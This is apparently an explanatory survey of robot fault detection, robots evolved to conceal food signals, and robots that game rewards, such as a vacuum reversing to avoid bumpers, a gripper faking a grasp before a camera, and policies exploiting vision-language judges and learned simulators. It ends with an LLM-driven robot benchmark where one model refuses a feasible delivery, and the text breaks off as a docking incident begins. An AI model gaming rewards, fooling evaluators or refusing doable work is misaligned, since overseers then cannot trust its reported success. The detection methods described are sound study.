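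When the whole swarm was doing one thing, such as flocking or gathering, it correctly identified a robot with a motor fault or one of two kinds of sensor fault 89% of the time on average. The rate fell to 55% for proximity sensors stuck at zero, partly because healthy neighbours moved out of the faulty robot's way and hid the problem. It was 32% for a sensor that misjudged the distance and direction of other robots. In a foraging task, the swarm detected this last fault only 1% of the time, because the detector observed only behaviour and robots used the sensor so seldom that the faulty one behaved like the rest.

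In swarms with no faulty robots, the detector classed robots as normal between 97% and 99% of the time. Suppose it wrongly flags each healthy robot 2% of the time and detects a faulty one 89% of the time. In a swarm with 19 healthy robots and one faulty one, about 70% of its flags would be correct. If the swarm contained a faulty robot only 1% of the time, about 2% would be correct. Removing robots after a single flag would therefore remove many healthy ones. Tarapore and colleagues found that collecting results for longer reduced false alarms but delayed detection.

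Some false alarms came from robots that had good reason to behave unusually. In two flocking trials, the detector flagged between one and five robots that wandered for 40 to 120 seconds before they met the flock. A faulty robot can also disrupt its neighbours. In *Ratio-Based Signaling for Source-Victim Separation in Swarm Fault Detection*, Cui (2026) addresses the problem of telling the robot that caused a disruption from those it disrupted. This matters in trials like Bjerknes and Winfield's, where a healthy robot trapped beside an anchor may look as faulty as the anchor.

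### When the whole group changes

Because the detector compares robots with each other, it can adapt when they all change. Tarapore and colleagues had the swarm switch from one behaviour to another and back, such as from gathering to dispersing. Whether the robots switched all at once or one by one, false alarms averaged no more than 1%. When the researchers removed the resource that foraging robots were collecting, false alarms rose to 3% while the robots adjusted.

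The same flexibility makes the method poor at detecting a fault that affects every robot. If a software update made all but one of the 20 robots drive in circles, circling would be the common pattern, and the detector might flag the one that had missed the update. Gradual wear could cause a similar problem if all the robots wore at the same rate. *Detecting and diagnosing faults in autonomous robot swarms* describes another immune-inspired detector for gradual wear, which looks for robots that have degraded below a set threshold while they can still drive back for repair. Its tests used up to 20 simulated robots.

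Comparing each robot with its neighbours would not have detected the heap-building of 1996 either, because every robot was pushing cubes and avoiding obstacles in the same way. Someone had to look at the cubes to notice the heaps. The method can find a robot that behaves differently from the group, but it does not check whether the group is doing what the designers wanted.

Millard developed an alternative that uses an outside standard. Each robot simulates what its neighbours should do and compares the result with what they do. A fault shared by every robot could then show up as a difference from the simulation. Shefi and colleagues point out that small differences between simulated and real movement build up over time even when nothing is wrong, so the simulation needs regular correction.

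### Tests on real robots

Most of the evidence for these detectors comes from simulation. In *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots*, Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen (2019) tested their detector on seven real robots, using three tasks and several kinds of sensor and motor fault. They report that it detected faults reliably, even when the swarm changed its behaviour during a run. Seven robots are too few to show how it would perform in larger swarms, where anchoring does the most damage according to Bjerknes and Winfield's model.

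*Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) describes a neural network that learns how likely a robot's movement is, given the positions of the swarm, and flags robots whose movements are improbable. It is meant to catch robots that work against the group, including some with more advanced strategies. The researchers tested it in simulation and on real robots spreading out over an area. In contrast, *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) leaves field experiments with real robots and faults that affect many robots at once to future work.

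*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a much larger group of 96 real robots, which collect experience for a shared training system and rely on a simpler check. If a robot's control process stops responding or a message to it cannot be delivered, software restarts that process while the other robots carry on. During one run, a robot lost the link to a motion sensor in its base at 11:24 and was collecting data again at 11:37, after an 11-minute restart. This check works for robots that do not depend on each other to move. In Bjerknes and Winfield's swarm, a robot with dead motors would still have responded, so the check would have missed the fault while that robot held the others back.

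## Robots that evolved to hide their signals

People wrote the rules for the robots that built heaps and the swarms that gathered at a beacon, and those robots had no reason to compete. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues in Lausanne studied when robots would evolve to signal the location of food. Simulated evolution produced these robots' rules, and robots could gain by keeping others away from food. In one of the four conditions, the robots evolved to signal mostly when they were away from food.

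### The arena, the controller and the selection

Each trial began with ten small tracked robots at random positions in an arena three metres square. A food source stood near one corner and a poison source near the opposite corner. Both gave off red light visible across the arena. To tell them apart, a robot had to drive onto the paper disc under one and read the disc's shade with a floor sensor. Each robot also had a 360-degree camera and a ring of lights that could glow blue.

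A trial lasted one minute, divided into 1,200 steps. A robot gained a point for every step at the food and lost one for every step at the poison. Robots neither gained nor lost points for emitting blue light. Only eight robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed each other away.

The controller was a neural network that connected its inputs directly to its outputs. The version in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) had 11 inputs. Two registered food and poison, eight measured the red and blue light in each quarter of the camera's view, and one was a constant. After a robot left a food or poison disc, the matching input faded by 5% per step, to about a third of its value after one second. Two outputs drove the tracks and a third controlled the blue light. The network calculated each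 output from a weighted sum of all the inputs, and the light came on when its sum was above zero.

The 33 weights stayed fixed throughout a robot's life, so any improvement had to come between generations. A "genome" of 264 bits, initially random, encoded the weights. The population consisted of 1,000 robots in 100 groups. In each of 500 generations, the program selected 200 robots, recombined their genomes in pairs, and altered each bit with a probability of 1%. The researchers repeated the process 20 times for each condition.

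One such run contains half a million one-minute trials, which would take physical robots almost a year of nonstop running. The evolution therefore took place in a simulator that modelled the robots' physics. Floreano and colleagues then loaded evolved genomes into real robots and reported that the robots behaved as they had in simulation. All the measurements of concealment come from the simulator.

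### From random flashing to darkness

Concealment appeared when the robots in each group were unrelated and the program selected the highest-scoring individuals. In all 20 runs, the robots tended to emit blue light far from the food. Yet in 17 runs they still tended to approach blue light, which seemed a poor way to find food.

To explain this, Mitri and colleagues first ran an experiment in which the robots could not control their lights. Each light came on at random half the time, and only the robots' movements and responses could evolve. As the robots got better at finding food and staying near it, more of them gathered there, so more blue light came from that spot. After nine generations, the robots were significantly attracted to blue light. The light had become a cue, the biological term for something that informs others although it did not evolve to do so.

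The researchers then allowed the lights to evolve as well. For the first three generations, a robot was about as likely to have its light on as off, wherever it was. Because robots crowded around the food, their random light again gave information about where it was. To measure this, the researchers ranked the four quarters of each robot's view by the amount of blue light and recorded the proportion of times the food lay in the brightest quarter (p₁), the second brightest (p₂) and so on. The uncertainty about the food's direction is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is greatest, at log 4, when the food is equally likely to lie in any quarter. The information index is (log 4 − H) / log 4, which runs from 0 when the light is useless to 1 when it is a perfect guide. The index peaked at 0.12 in generation 16.

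Even this weak cue brought more robots to the food. A robot that lit up there risked attracting competitors that would push it away and lower its score. Robots whose weights happened to keep the light off near food tended to score better and leave more offspring. The index had fallen steeply by generation 46, and after generation 52 robots were consistently less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

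### Why some robots kept signalling

In the last ten generations, robots had their lights on for an average of 13% of their time near the food, compared with about 50% at the start. Robots varied widely, with 61.5% never lighting up there and 11.2% doing so more than half the time.

According to Mitri and colleagues, selection against signalling weakened as signalling became rarer. When few robots light up at the food, blue light is a poor guide to it, so robots evolve to respond less to the light. A robot that does light up then attracts fewer competitors and loses fewer points. Mutation keeps producing such robots, and selection removes them only slowly.

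The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. The researchers estimated the pressure to stop signalling in each generation from the correlation between a robot's signalling near food and its score. This pressure tended to be greater when robots were more attracted to blue light, but the correlation between the two averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs.

The researchers also cut the mutation rate a hundredfold after generation 250. Signalling near the food fell by a third, as the explanation predicts, but the light remained just as informative. With fewer mutations, more robots found the food and stayed there, and their numbers made up for the lower rate of signalling.

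### How relatedness and selection changed the result

Floreano and colleagues compared groups of ten clones with groups of unrelated robots. They also compared selecting the best 200 individuals with selecting every robot in the best 20 groups. In each of the four conditions, control robots evolved with their blue lights disabled.

| Group members | Selection | Signals that evolved | Score compared with robots without lights |
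|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best groups | Near food in 12 runs, near poison in 8 | Higher |
| Clones | Best individuals | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best groups | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Mostly away from food | 4.7% lower |

In the first three conditions, the signals were honest. Where robots lit up near food, others generally approached blue light, and where they lit up near poison, others generally avoided the light. Being able to signal raised scores by 7.1% to 16.7%.

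A genome that keeps the light off near food has no advantage in a group of clones, because all ten robots have it and all ten take longer to find the food. Selecting whole groups has a similar effect, since a robot's genome is passed on only if its neighbours also score well. But a robot competing as an individual against unrelated neighbours can gain when they fail to find the food.

Honest signalling was not always efficient. Among clones selected by group, runs in which robots signalled food scored higher than runs in which they signalled poison, but none of the poison-signalling runs switched during the last 200 generations. Changing only the signal or only the response would have made the robots misread each other, so evolution could not reach the better system through small steps that each improved performance.

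In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010) tested five levels of relatedness in groups of eight robots, always selecting individuals. The more closely related the robots were, the more reliably blue light indicated the direction of the food, and the higher they scored. When the researchers made the robots blind to blue light, scores no longer rose significantly with relatedness, which supports the view that signalling caused the higher scores.

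For a designer who wanted a team to collect as much food as possible, concealment would be unintended behaviour. It arose because each robot was trained to outscore its neighbours, not because of a loophole in the reward. The robots earned their points by finding food and staying there. The review *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* describes the general pattern that a swarm does better at its designer's task when each robot's interest is closer to the group's.

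However, rewarding the group can slow learning. Among the control robots without lights, unrelated robots selected by group had the lowest scores. A likely reason is that selecting a whole group also passes on the genomes of its weakest members.

### Whether the robots deceived each other

Press reports described the robots as liars. MIT Technology Review's *Robots Evolve to Deceive* (2007) said they had learned to trick outsiders, and Engadget's *Researchers create robots that can learn to lie and deceive, on purpose* (2009) also attributed intent to them. The researchers had encouraged MIT Technology Review's description by calling the behaviour a "deceptive signaling strategy" in their 2007 paper, but in their 2009 paper they wrote of concealing and suppressing information instead. Mitri's doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (2009), said that the robots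 had not evolved to deceive each other.

With this controller, the robots could not have deceived each other "on purpose", as Engadget put it. To do so, a robot would need to represent what another robot will believe or do. This network had inputs for food, poison and coloured light, and its only memory was the fading trace of a disc. It could turn off the light when the food input was high, but it could not predict that a neighbour would stay away as a result. The effect on neighbours played a part only in selection, when the program kept the genomes of robots that had scored well.

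Biologists also use "deception" without implying intent, as when great tits give false alarm calls that scare others away from food. Mitri's thesis defines a deceptive signal as one that evolved because it leaves those who receive it worse off than those who don't. A robot that stays dark at the food doesn't meet this definition, because its neighbours are no worse off than if it had no light.

Lights elsewhere in the arena could count as deceptive if they drew robots away from the food. Gizmodo's *Scientists Invent Robots That Lie, Real Bender Closer Than Ever* went further, reporting that robots had signalled lies about the poison. Robots did light up more often near the poison than near the food, but perhaps only because they went dark at the food.

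The better evidence for deception is that robots with lights scored 4.7% lower than robots without them. Mitri attributes this to the 2.3% of robots that were most strongly attracted to or repelled by blue light, whose average score was close to zero. Robots slightly attracted to blue light had the best average score, 0.29, which suggests that following it a little did no harm. But the 2.3% would lower an average of 0.29 by only about 2%, so they may not explain the whole 4.7% loss. Some robots may have been misled, but the experiments provide much stronger evidence of concealment than of deception.

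### What revealed the change

The most direct evidence of concealment came from measuring the share of time that robots kept their lights on at the food, at the poison and in the rest of the arena. Mitri and colleagues calculated this in every generation by dividing the time robots spent with their lights on in each place by the total time they spent there. The division was essential because a growing crowd at the food could produce more blue light even while each robot signalled less.

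In a second test, the researchers placed each robot near a stationary robot with its blue light on and recorded whether it moved closer or further away over ten steps. The two tests showed that the robots had changed both when they signalled and how they reacted to signals.

In the 2010 experiments, Mitri and colleagues found that relatedness strongly affected where robots produced blue light, but they found no significant correlation between relatedness and the total amount. Measuring only the total would therefore have missed this effect.

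The foraging score rose substantially over the 500 generations even as the robots began to conceal the food, so a developer watching only that score would have thought training was succeeding. Detecting the 4.7% loss required a comparison with the robots whose lights were disabled, and even that comparison did not show how the other robots were using their lights.

Robots can also reach the same score with very different signals. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication in evolved e-puck robots*, evolved pairs of simulated robots that had to find a feeding zone and could send each other a one-bit signal. The two robots shared a genome and a team score, so neither could gain by hiding food from the other. Three runs of the same program ended with almost equal scores, where 1 would mean that both robots spent the whole trial on the food:

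| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.588 | 0.574 | 0.600 |
| Time signalling while on the food | 96.3% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Time signalling while off the food | 1.3% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Score with signals blocked | 0.460 | 0.571 | 0.103 |
| Loss of score in a larger arena | 5% | 36% | 23% |

In the first run, the signal meant that the sender was on the food. In the second run, the robots searched without signalling. In the third, they signalled almost constantly, which let each robot locate its partner.

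Blocking the signals showed which pairs relied on them. The collapse in the third run may not mean that the robots needed the information in the signals, because a network that evolved with an almost constant input may fail without it for other reasons. Montes-Gonzalez therefore also delivered the signals from random directions. The score fell to 0.203, which confirmed that the robots were using the direction. When the arena grew from 1 to 1.5 metres across, the pair that signalled food kept nearly all of its score, while the pair that never signalled lost more than a third.

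## Trained robots that earn reward in unintended ways

The robots that evolved to hide their signals earned points by finding food, as the researchers wanted, but a trained robot can also raise its score without doing the intended task. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title term for behaviour that meets an objective's literal terms but not its purpose. This is also commonly called reward hacking. The robot does not have to look for a loophole, because training strengthens any behaviour that raises the reward.

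### A vacuum that drove backwards

In a November 2018 Twitter post, a hobbyist using the name Custard Smingleigh described connecting a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum, to teach it to get around without bumping into things. The reward encouraged speed and discouraged hits on the bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on its back.

The evidence for this well-known story is thin. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, included it in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list that credits a Tumblr blog for passing on the tweet. The account quoted there is three sentences long, has no code, video or training log, and leaves out how long the robot trained and how often it still hit the furniture. Krakovna's 2018 post *Specification gaming examples in AI* explains that the list combines earlier lists and invites readers to submit more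 cases, so an entry is not evidence that anyone has reproduced the result.

*Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, 2004) reports similar behaviour in a physical Lego robot that ran its learning program on board. The robot could move forward, turn left or turn right, and it earned reward for staying on a marked path. It learned to alternate left and right turns so that it zigzagged slowly backwards along a straight stretch and never had to follow the bend. Its sensors were too limited to support a reward based on its position along the path, so Vamplew added a reward for choosing to move forward. The experiment makes Smingleigh's account more plausible but does not confirm it.

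Driving backwards can be a legitimate solution. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes physical robots with two wheels and two light sensors, which Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved to drive towards a light. Some backed into the light and others spun their way to it, so both kinds did what the experimenters wanted. The spinning robots were also less likely to get stuck in corners than robots with the textbook design.

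### Why reversing would pay

The vacuum's reward could favour driving backwards. Suppose the robot earns one point per metre and loses five for each bump its sensors register. Each minute, it covers 18 metres and hits something six times, whether it drives forwards or backwards.

| One minute of driving | Distance | Collisions | Registered bumps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 18 m | 6 | 6 | 18 − 30 = −12 |
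| Backwards | 18 m | 6 | 0 | 18 − 0 = +18 |

The robot hits the furniture equally often in both directions, but it earns 30 points more in reverse. Even if it drove forward at this speed without hitting anything, it would only match its score in reverse. If it slowed to 12 metres a minute to avoid collisions, it would earn 12 points, which is less than it earns by reversing.

A larger penalty would make the problem worse. At 50 points per bump, driving forwards would earn −282 a minute and driving backwards would still earn 18. A rear bumper would close this loophole, because both directions would then earn −12 at the original penalty. But a parked robot earns 0, so the robot would do best by not moving until it had learned to steer around things. Cutting the penalty to two points would make driving worthwhile again, but the robot would then earn 6 points a minute even while rushing around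 and hitting things.

### Comparing registered bumps with shocks

A developer cannot detect the problem in this example from the reward, because the reward is calculated from the same bumper that misses the collisions. The developer needs a second sensor that the reward does not use. An accelerometer, which measures sudden changes in speed, can detect a knock from any side. It also emits nothing that the vacuum senses, so it would not alter the vacuum's behaviour as the candle probably altered Elsie's.

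Suppose the accelerometer records all six collisions each minute, plus two jolts from door sills. Early in training, when the robot drives forwards, the accelerometer records eight shocks a minute and the bumper registers six hits. Once the robot has learned to reverse, the accelerometer still records eight shocks a minute, but the bumper registers no hits. The reward has risen by 30 points without any reduction in shocks.

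The developer could also calculate the share of shocks that occur within a fraction of a second of a registered bump. This share would fall from 75% to zero. Sorting the shocks without a matching bump by direction of travel would then show that they all happened while the robot was reversing.

The comparison needs some calibration, because a gentle push against a curtain may produce no measurable shock and a rough floor may produce many. The developer could drive the robot into known obstacles from each side and choose a threshold that separates most collisions from ordinary driving.

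Adding the accelerometer to the reward might also improve the robot, but the sensor would no longer be an independent check. Training could then favour slow pushes that stay below the threshold, and the developer would need another way to detect them, such as an overhead camera.

### Judges that saw success where there was none

A reward can also come from a person's judgement. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. A neural network called a reward model learned to give each moment a reward so that the preferred clips had higher totals. If two clips have totals R₁ and R₂, the model's predicted chance that a person prefers the first is e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂). With totals of 2 and 1, the chance is about 73%. The robot then trained to increase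 the predicted reward. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The robot's reward model learned from the judgements of people who saw the grasp from one camera angle. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

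Clips in which the gripper covered the object looked like successes, so training would favour that position without any intention to deceive. Krakovna's list nevertheless describes the robot as pretending in order to trick the evaluator. A simulator could expose the error by reporting whether the fingers were touching the object. A physical robot would need a second camera or touch sensors in its fingers.

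Christiano and colleagues also found that people had to keep giving feedback as the robot or game-playing program changed. When they collected all the comparisons for the video game Pong at the start, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Later comparisons could have corrected this, because a person can see that nobody is scoring. They would not have corrected the gripper if people kept viewing it from the same angle, because the people themselves were mistaken. The same limit applies when users' ratings help train a chatbot.

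Developers now also use vision-language models, which process images as well as text, to judge whether a robot has succeeded. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy to assemble a nut using only rewards from such a model. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. The model often signalled success too early, and the policy learned to produce the situations that triggered this error. The researchers could detect this because the environment also recorded true success, which they did not use in training.

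Models make similar errors when they judge physical robots. *RoboReward* (2026) examined how Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed for robotics, scored recordings of robots. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that held a toy monkey above a towel without clearly putting it down, and 2 out of 5 to a robot that opened a drawer as intended. In training, the first error can reinforce a failure, and the second weakens the signal from a success. These examples do not show that a physical robot had learned to seek out such errors, as the policy in the nut-assembly task did.

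### A bicycle that rode in circles

Some loopholes come from rewards that designers add to make learning easier. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. An untrained program seldom reaches a distant goal by chance, so they also rewarded progress along the way, a technique called reward shaping. In their first experiments, the program earned reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal.

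Krakovna's list wrongly puts the goal at the centre of the circles. A rider circling the goal at a constant distance never gets closer to it, so would earn no reward for progress.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this problem. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, to indicate how promising it is. For the bicycle, this could be minus the distance to the goal in metres. When the bicycle moves from state s to state s′, the extra reward is:

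F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is a number no greater than 1. The learner multiplies a reward by γ once for every step before the reward arrives, so later rewards count for less.

Suppose first that γ is 1. Riding from 100 metres away to 90 metres earns −90 − (−100), or 10 points. Riding back loses those 10 points, so the circle earns nothing. Any closed loop also earns nothing, because the potential of each state is added when the bicycle arrives and subtracted when it leaves. Under the original scheme, the bicycle would have kept the 10 points and could have earned 10 more on every lap.

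If γ is less than 1, the extra rewards from a single loop may not add up to exactly zero, but looping still gives the rider no advantage. The discounted total of the extra rewards over T steps is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because all the terms in between cancel. As T grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the rider started. For a rider who starts 100 metres away, this discounted total is therefore 100 points, whether the rider circles forever, stands still or goes straight to the goal. Only the main reward, for reaching the goal, can make one of these choices better than another.

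Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other form of extra reward might make an inferior policy look best. Krakovna's list cites their paper for a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to vibrate against it as fast as possible. With γ equal to 1, a potential of 1 while touching the ball and 0 otherwise would remove the net gain from vibrating, because losing contact would subtract as much reward as making contact added.

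Potential-based shaping preserves whatever behaviour the main reward favours, including behaviour that exploits loopholes. In the vacuum example, the main reward consists of distance and registered bumps, so adding a potential would leave reversing with the same reward advantage. The proof also concerns the best possible policy, and a robot with limited training may learn a worse one. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most studies of the method had used grid worlds and other small systems, while robotics mainly relied on ordinary shaping.

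### Rewards written by language models

Walking robots often need many reward terms, and language models can now help write them. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) cites Eureka, a system whose generated reward code matched or outperformed human-designed rewards on walking and object-handling tasks. The paper's own AI agent had the narrower job of finding reward terms in openly available code and tuning them for a four-legged robot.

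*From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) restricts the language model further. GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 propose the form of rules about how the robot should move over time, but the numbers in those rules come from recordings of expert movement. The method also discards any rule that the expert consistently breaks in the recordings. The reward measures how well the robot satisfies the remaining rules. The researchers tested the method only in simulation.

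This filter can remove a rule that punishes good movement, but it is less likely to catch one that fails to punish bad movement. An expert driving the vacuum forwards would seldom hit anything, so the rule "avoid registered bumps" would pass. The missing rear bumper would show up only in a recording of bad driving, in which the robot reversed into a table leg.

Published cases of robots exploiting reward formulas written by language models are hard to find. In the clearest recent examples of robots exploiting rewards, such as the nut-assembly task, a model scores the behaviour directly instead of writing a formula.

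### Faults in the score and faults in the simulator

Lehman and colleagues collected 32 first-hand anecdotes from researchers in digital evolution, most of them about simulations. The organisers chose from 90 submissions and called the result a "greatest hits" selection, so it shows the many forms that loopholes can take but gives little evidence of how common they are.

Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump, at first scoring each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some creatures evolved into tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then measured the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures scored nearly ten times better than before, and the reason became clear only when they were watched. They had evolved a long pole with a heavy top, and they kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole high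 into the air.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that divided time into steps. To reduce computation, the simulator used longer steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots evolved with only a few cells, and during a long step their lowest cells could sink through the floor before the simulator detected contact. The simulator then pushed the cells back up, which added energy that the robots used to vibrate across the ground. To prevent this, the researchers raised the minimum robot size, increased the damping at the floor and changed how the simulator calculated its steps.

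Cheney's loophole was in the simulated physics. A real floor would not supply the free energy, so the robots would probably fail to move on hardware and the fault would be obvious. Krcah's loophole was in the score, and a flawed score can reward the wrong behaviour on hardware too, as it did with Vamplew's Lego robot.

An unusually good score can be a warning sign. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and was sometimes recorded as zero, which the program scored as a perfectly gentle landing.

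### Checks before a policy reaches hardware

Developers accept the risk of simulator errors because learning on a physical robot is slow and dangerous. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) explains that a two-legged robot typically needs tens of millions of interactions to learn a stable gait. On hardware, that would take months of continuous operation, with frequent falls and constant supervision.

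One precaution is system identification, in which engineers measure the real robot's motors and adjust the simulator to match. Another is domain randomisation, which varies the simulated robot and its surroundings during training. *PGTT* (2025), which trained a legged robot to cross difficult terrain, varied the masses of the robot's parts, its default joint positions, the strength of its motor responses, and the friction in its joints and on the ground. A policy that depends on one exact value will fail in many of these variations and earn less reward. According to *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026), the disadvantage is that training produces an average solution that does not perfectly suit any particular robot or environment.

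Neither precaution corrects the reward. A developer could train the vacuum on a thousand combinations of floor friction and motor strength, and reversing would still earn reward in every one, because none of the simulated robots would have a rear bumper.

Some simulators are neural networks trained on recordings to predict how a robot will move. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes how policies exploited such simulators of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The researchers rebuilt the simulators from 10,000 rows of recorded data. The simulators were accurate on recordings not used to train them, but policies trained in them were useless. Policies trained in the simulators built on a single network fell there in at most one of 512 episodes, but fell in all 80 episodes when the researchers ran them with a physics engine.

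The recordings did not contain a single fall, so the networks could not learn from them what falling looked like. Training then drew the policies towards movements that the simulators wrongly treated as safe. The states and commands of the failed policies were between 6.6 and 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of a working policy. A developer can measure this distance before risking a robot, and a large value gives reason to distrust the simulated score. A smaller distance does not guarantee safety. The policy from the simulator's original public release stayed closer to the data, at 1.9 times the working policy's distance, but that simulator failed to predict any of the eight falls the researchers tested it on.

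Short trials on the real robot can supply data to correct a simulator, provided the robot performs well enough to produce useful examples. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes a test of this method on Digit, a humanoid robot that fell whenever it tried to walk backwards. The trials therefore produced no valid examples of backward walking, and the researchers could not find simulator settings that reproduced the fall. Policies trained further in the adjusted simulator still made the robot fall when walking backwards.

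## A language model driving a robot vacuum

The robots that drove backwards or rode in circles had learned how to move during long training. A general-purpose language model can drive a robot without that training if it is given a written list of the robot's controls. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real-world jobs, tried this in its office with models available in 2025. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, including an incident in which a model wrote pages of mock breakdown because its robot could not recharge.

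### How the model controlled the robot

In many robots, a language model plans the steps and a second program, usually a learned motor policy, turns each step into movements. Sharrock and colleagues wanted to test the planner alone, so they picked the TurtleBot 4, which is simple enough to need no learned policy. It is a small wheeled research robot on a base from iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum. It has a camera and a lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances), and its standard software builds maps, finds paths and avoids obstacles.

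At each step, the model received the latest images and readings, wrote out its reasoning and picked one action. The robot carried it out, and the result became part of the model's next input. The model could drive a set distance, turn by a set angle, wait, dock, undock, check the battery, take a photo, look at a map, or send the robot to a point on it. It could also exchange messages with staff on Slack, an office chat service.

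The system prompt described the model as a robot office manager with no arms and a tray that people could put things on. It did not explain how to carry out a delivery.

### Six tasks and their scores

The tasks all came from one errand, fetching butter:

- **Search.** Leave the dock and find some packages near the exit.
- **Infer.** Say which package probably contains butter. One was a paper bag with a label about keeping food cold.
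- **Absence.** Take the butter to a user, and notice that the user is no longer at the place marked on the map.
- **Wait.** Deliver the butter and stay until the user confirms taking it.
- **Plan.** Reach the kitchen in moves of no more than four metres each.
- **Full delivery.** Collect the butter, deliver it and return to the dock within 15 minutes.

Each model attempted each task five times. Three people also drove the robot through a web page, using the same tools as the models. They did not know the tasks or the layout beforehand.

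| | Search | Infer | Absence | Wait | Plan | Full delivery | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 27% |
| Grok 4 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
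| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Gemini ER 1.5 had extra training for robotics but did worse than the general model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five trials are too few to say much about any single score. A model that fails all five could still have a true success rate of about 45%, by the same calculation that applies to safety tests with no failures. But the gap between the people and the models is much too wide to be due to chance in so few trials.

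Some scores also misrepresent what the robot did. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the kitchen in three of five planning trials, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute this to luck. The models kept choosing points on a straight line to the kitchen, regardless of walls, and repeated failed moves made the robot drift around a corner until the kitchen was within four metres. In the butter-bag task, the same model identified the right bag as a likely match, turned the robot to get a better view, turned too far and gave up. That counted as a failure, although checking before answering is usually good behaviour in a robot.

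Grok 4's errors on the waiting task were simpler. In one trial, it announced the delivery and sent the robot back to its dock six seconds later. The human participants also failed a third of their waiting trials, so the messaging set-up may have made the task harder.

### Stairs and missing knowledge of the body

During testing, a model drove the robot down a flight of stairs. Nobody had told it that the robot had wheels, and once staff did, it began to avoid stairs. The model may have made this mistake because language models learn about buildings mostly from text by and about people, who use stairs to get between floors. A list of actions such as "drive" and "rotate" doesn't make it obvious enough that the robot can't use them.

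Adding a line to the prompt solved the problem for one hazard on one simple robot. Sharrock and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every physical limit of a more complex machine. Descriptions of the body can also lead a model to refuse tasks the robot can do. Llama 4 Maverick sometimes declined to fetch butter because the robot had no arms, even though the prompt explained that the robot could carry things on its tray.

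In another case, the model identified some stairs as a danger and drove closer to photograph them as a warning to staff, but it misjudged the movement and went over the edge. Poor control of small movements caused this fall, so information about the wheels would not have prevented it. Household robot vacuums usually have downward-facing sensors that stop them at a drop, which could prevent both kinds of fall without relying on the model. Sharrock and colleagues do not say whether their robot had one switched on.

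Newer models also depend on a description of the body they control. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, direct a simulated robot through ten tasks. They then removed the description of the gripper, including its size, axes and advice on making contact. Successes fell from nine to seven, which could be chance. But the average number of decisions per task rose from 16.7 to 51.6, and the model tended to keep the gripper at its starting angle instead of trying a better one.

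### Twenty-five attempts to dock

The docking incident happened early in the development of Butter-Bench, outside the scored trials. Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model from 2024, was controlling the robot. The robot's battery was running down, and its charging dock had malfunctioned. The program kept instructing the model to redock the robot, working step by step with the available tools.

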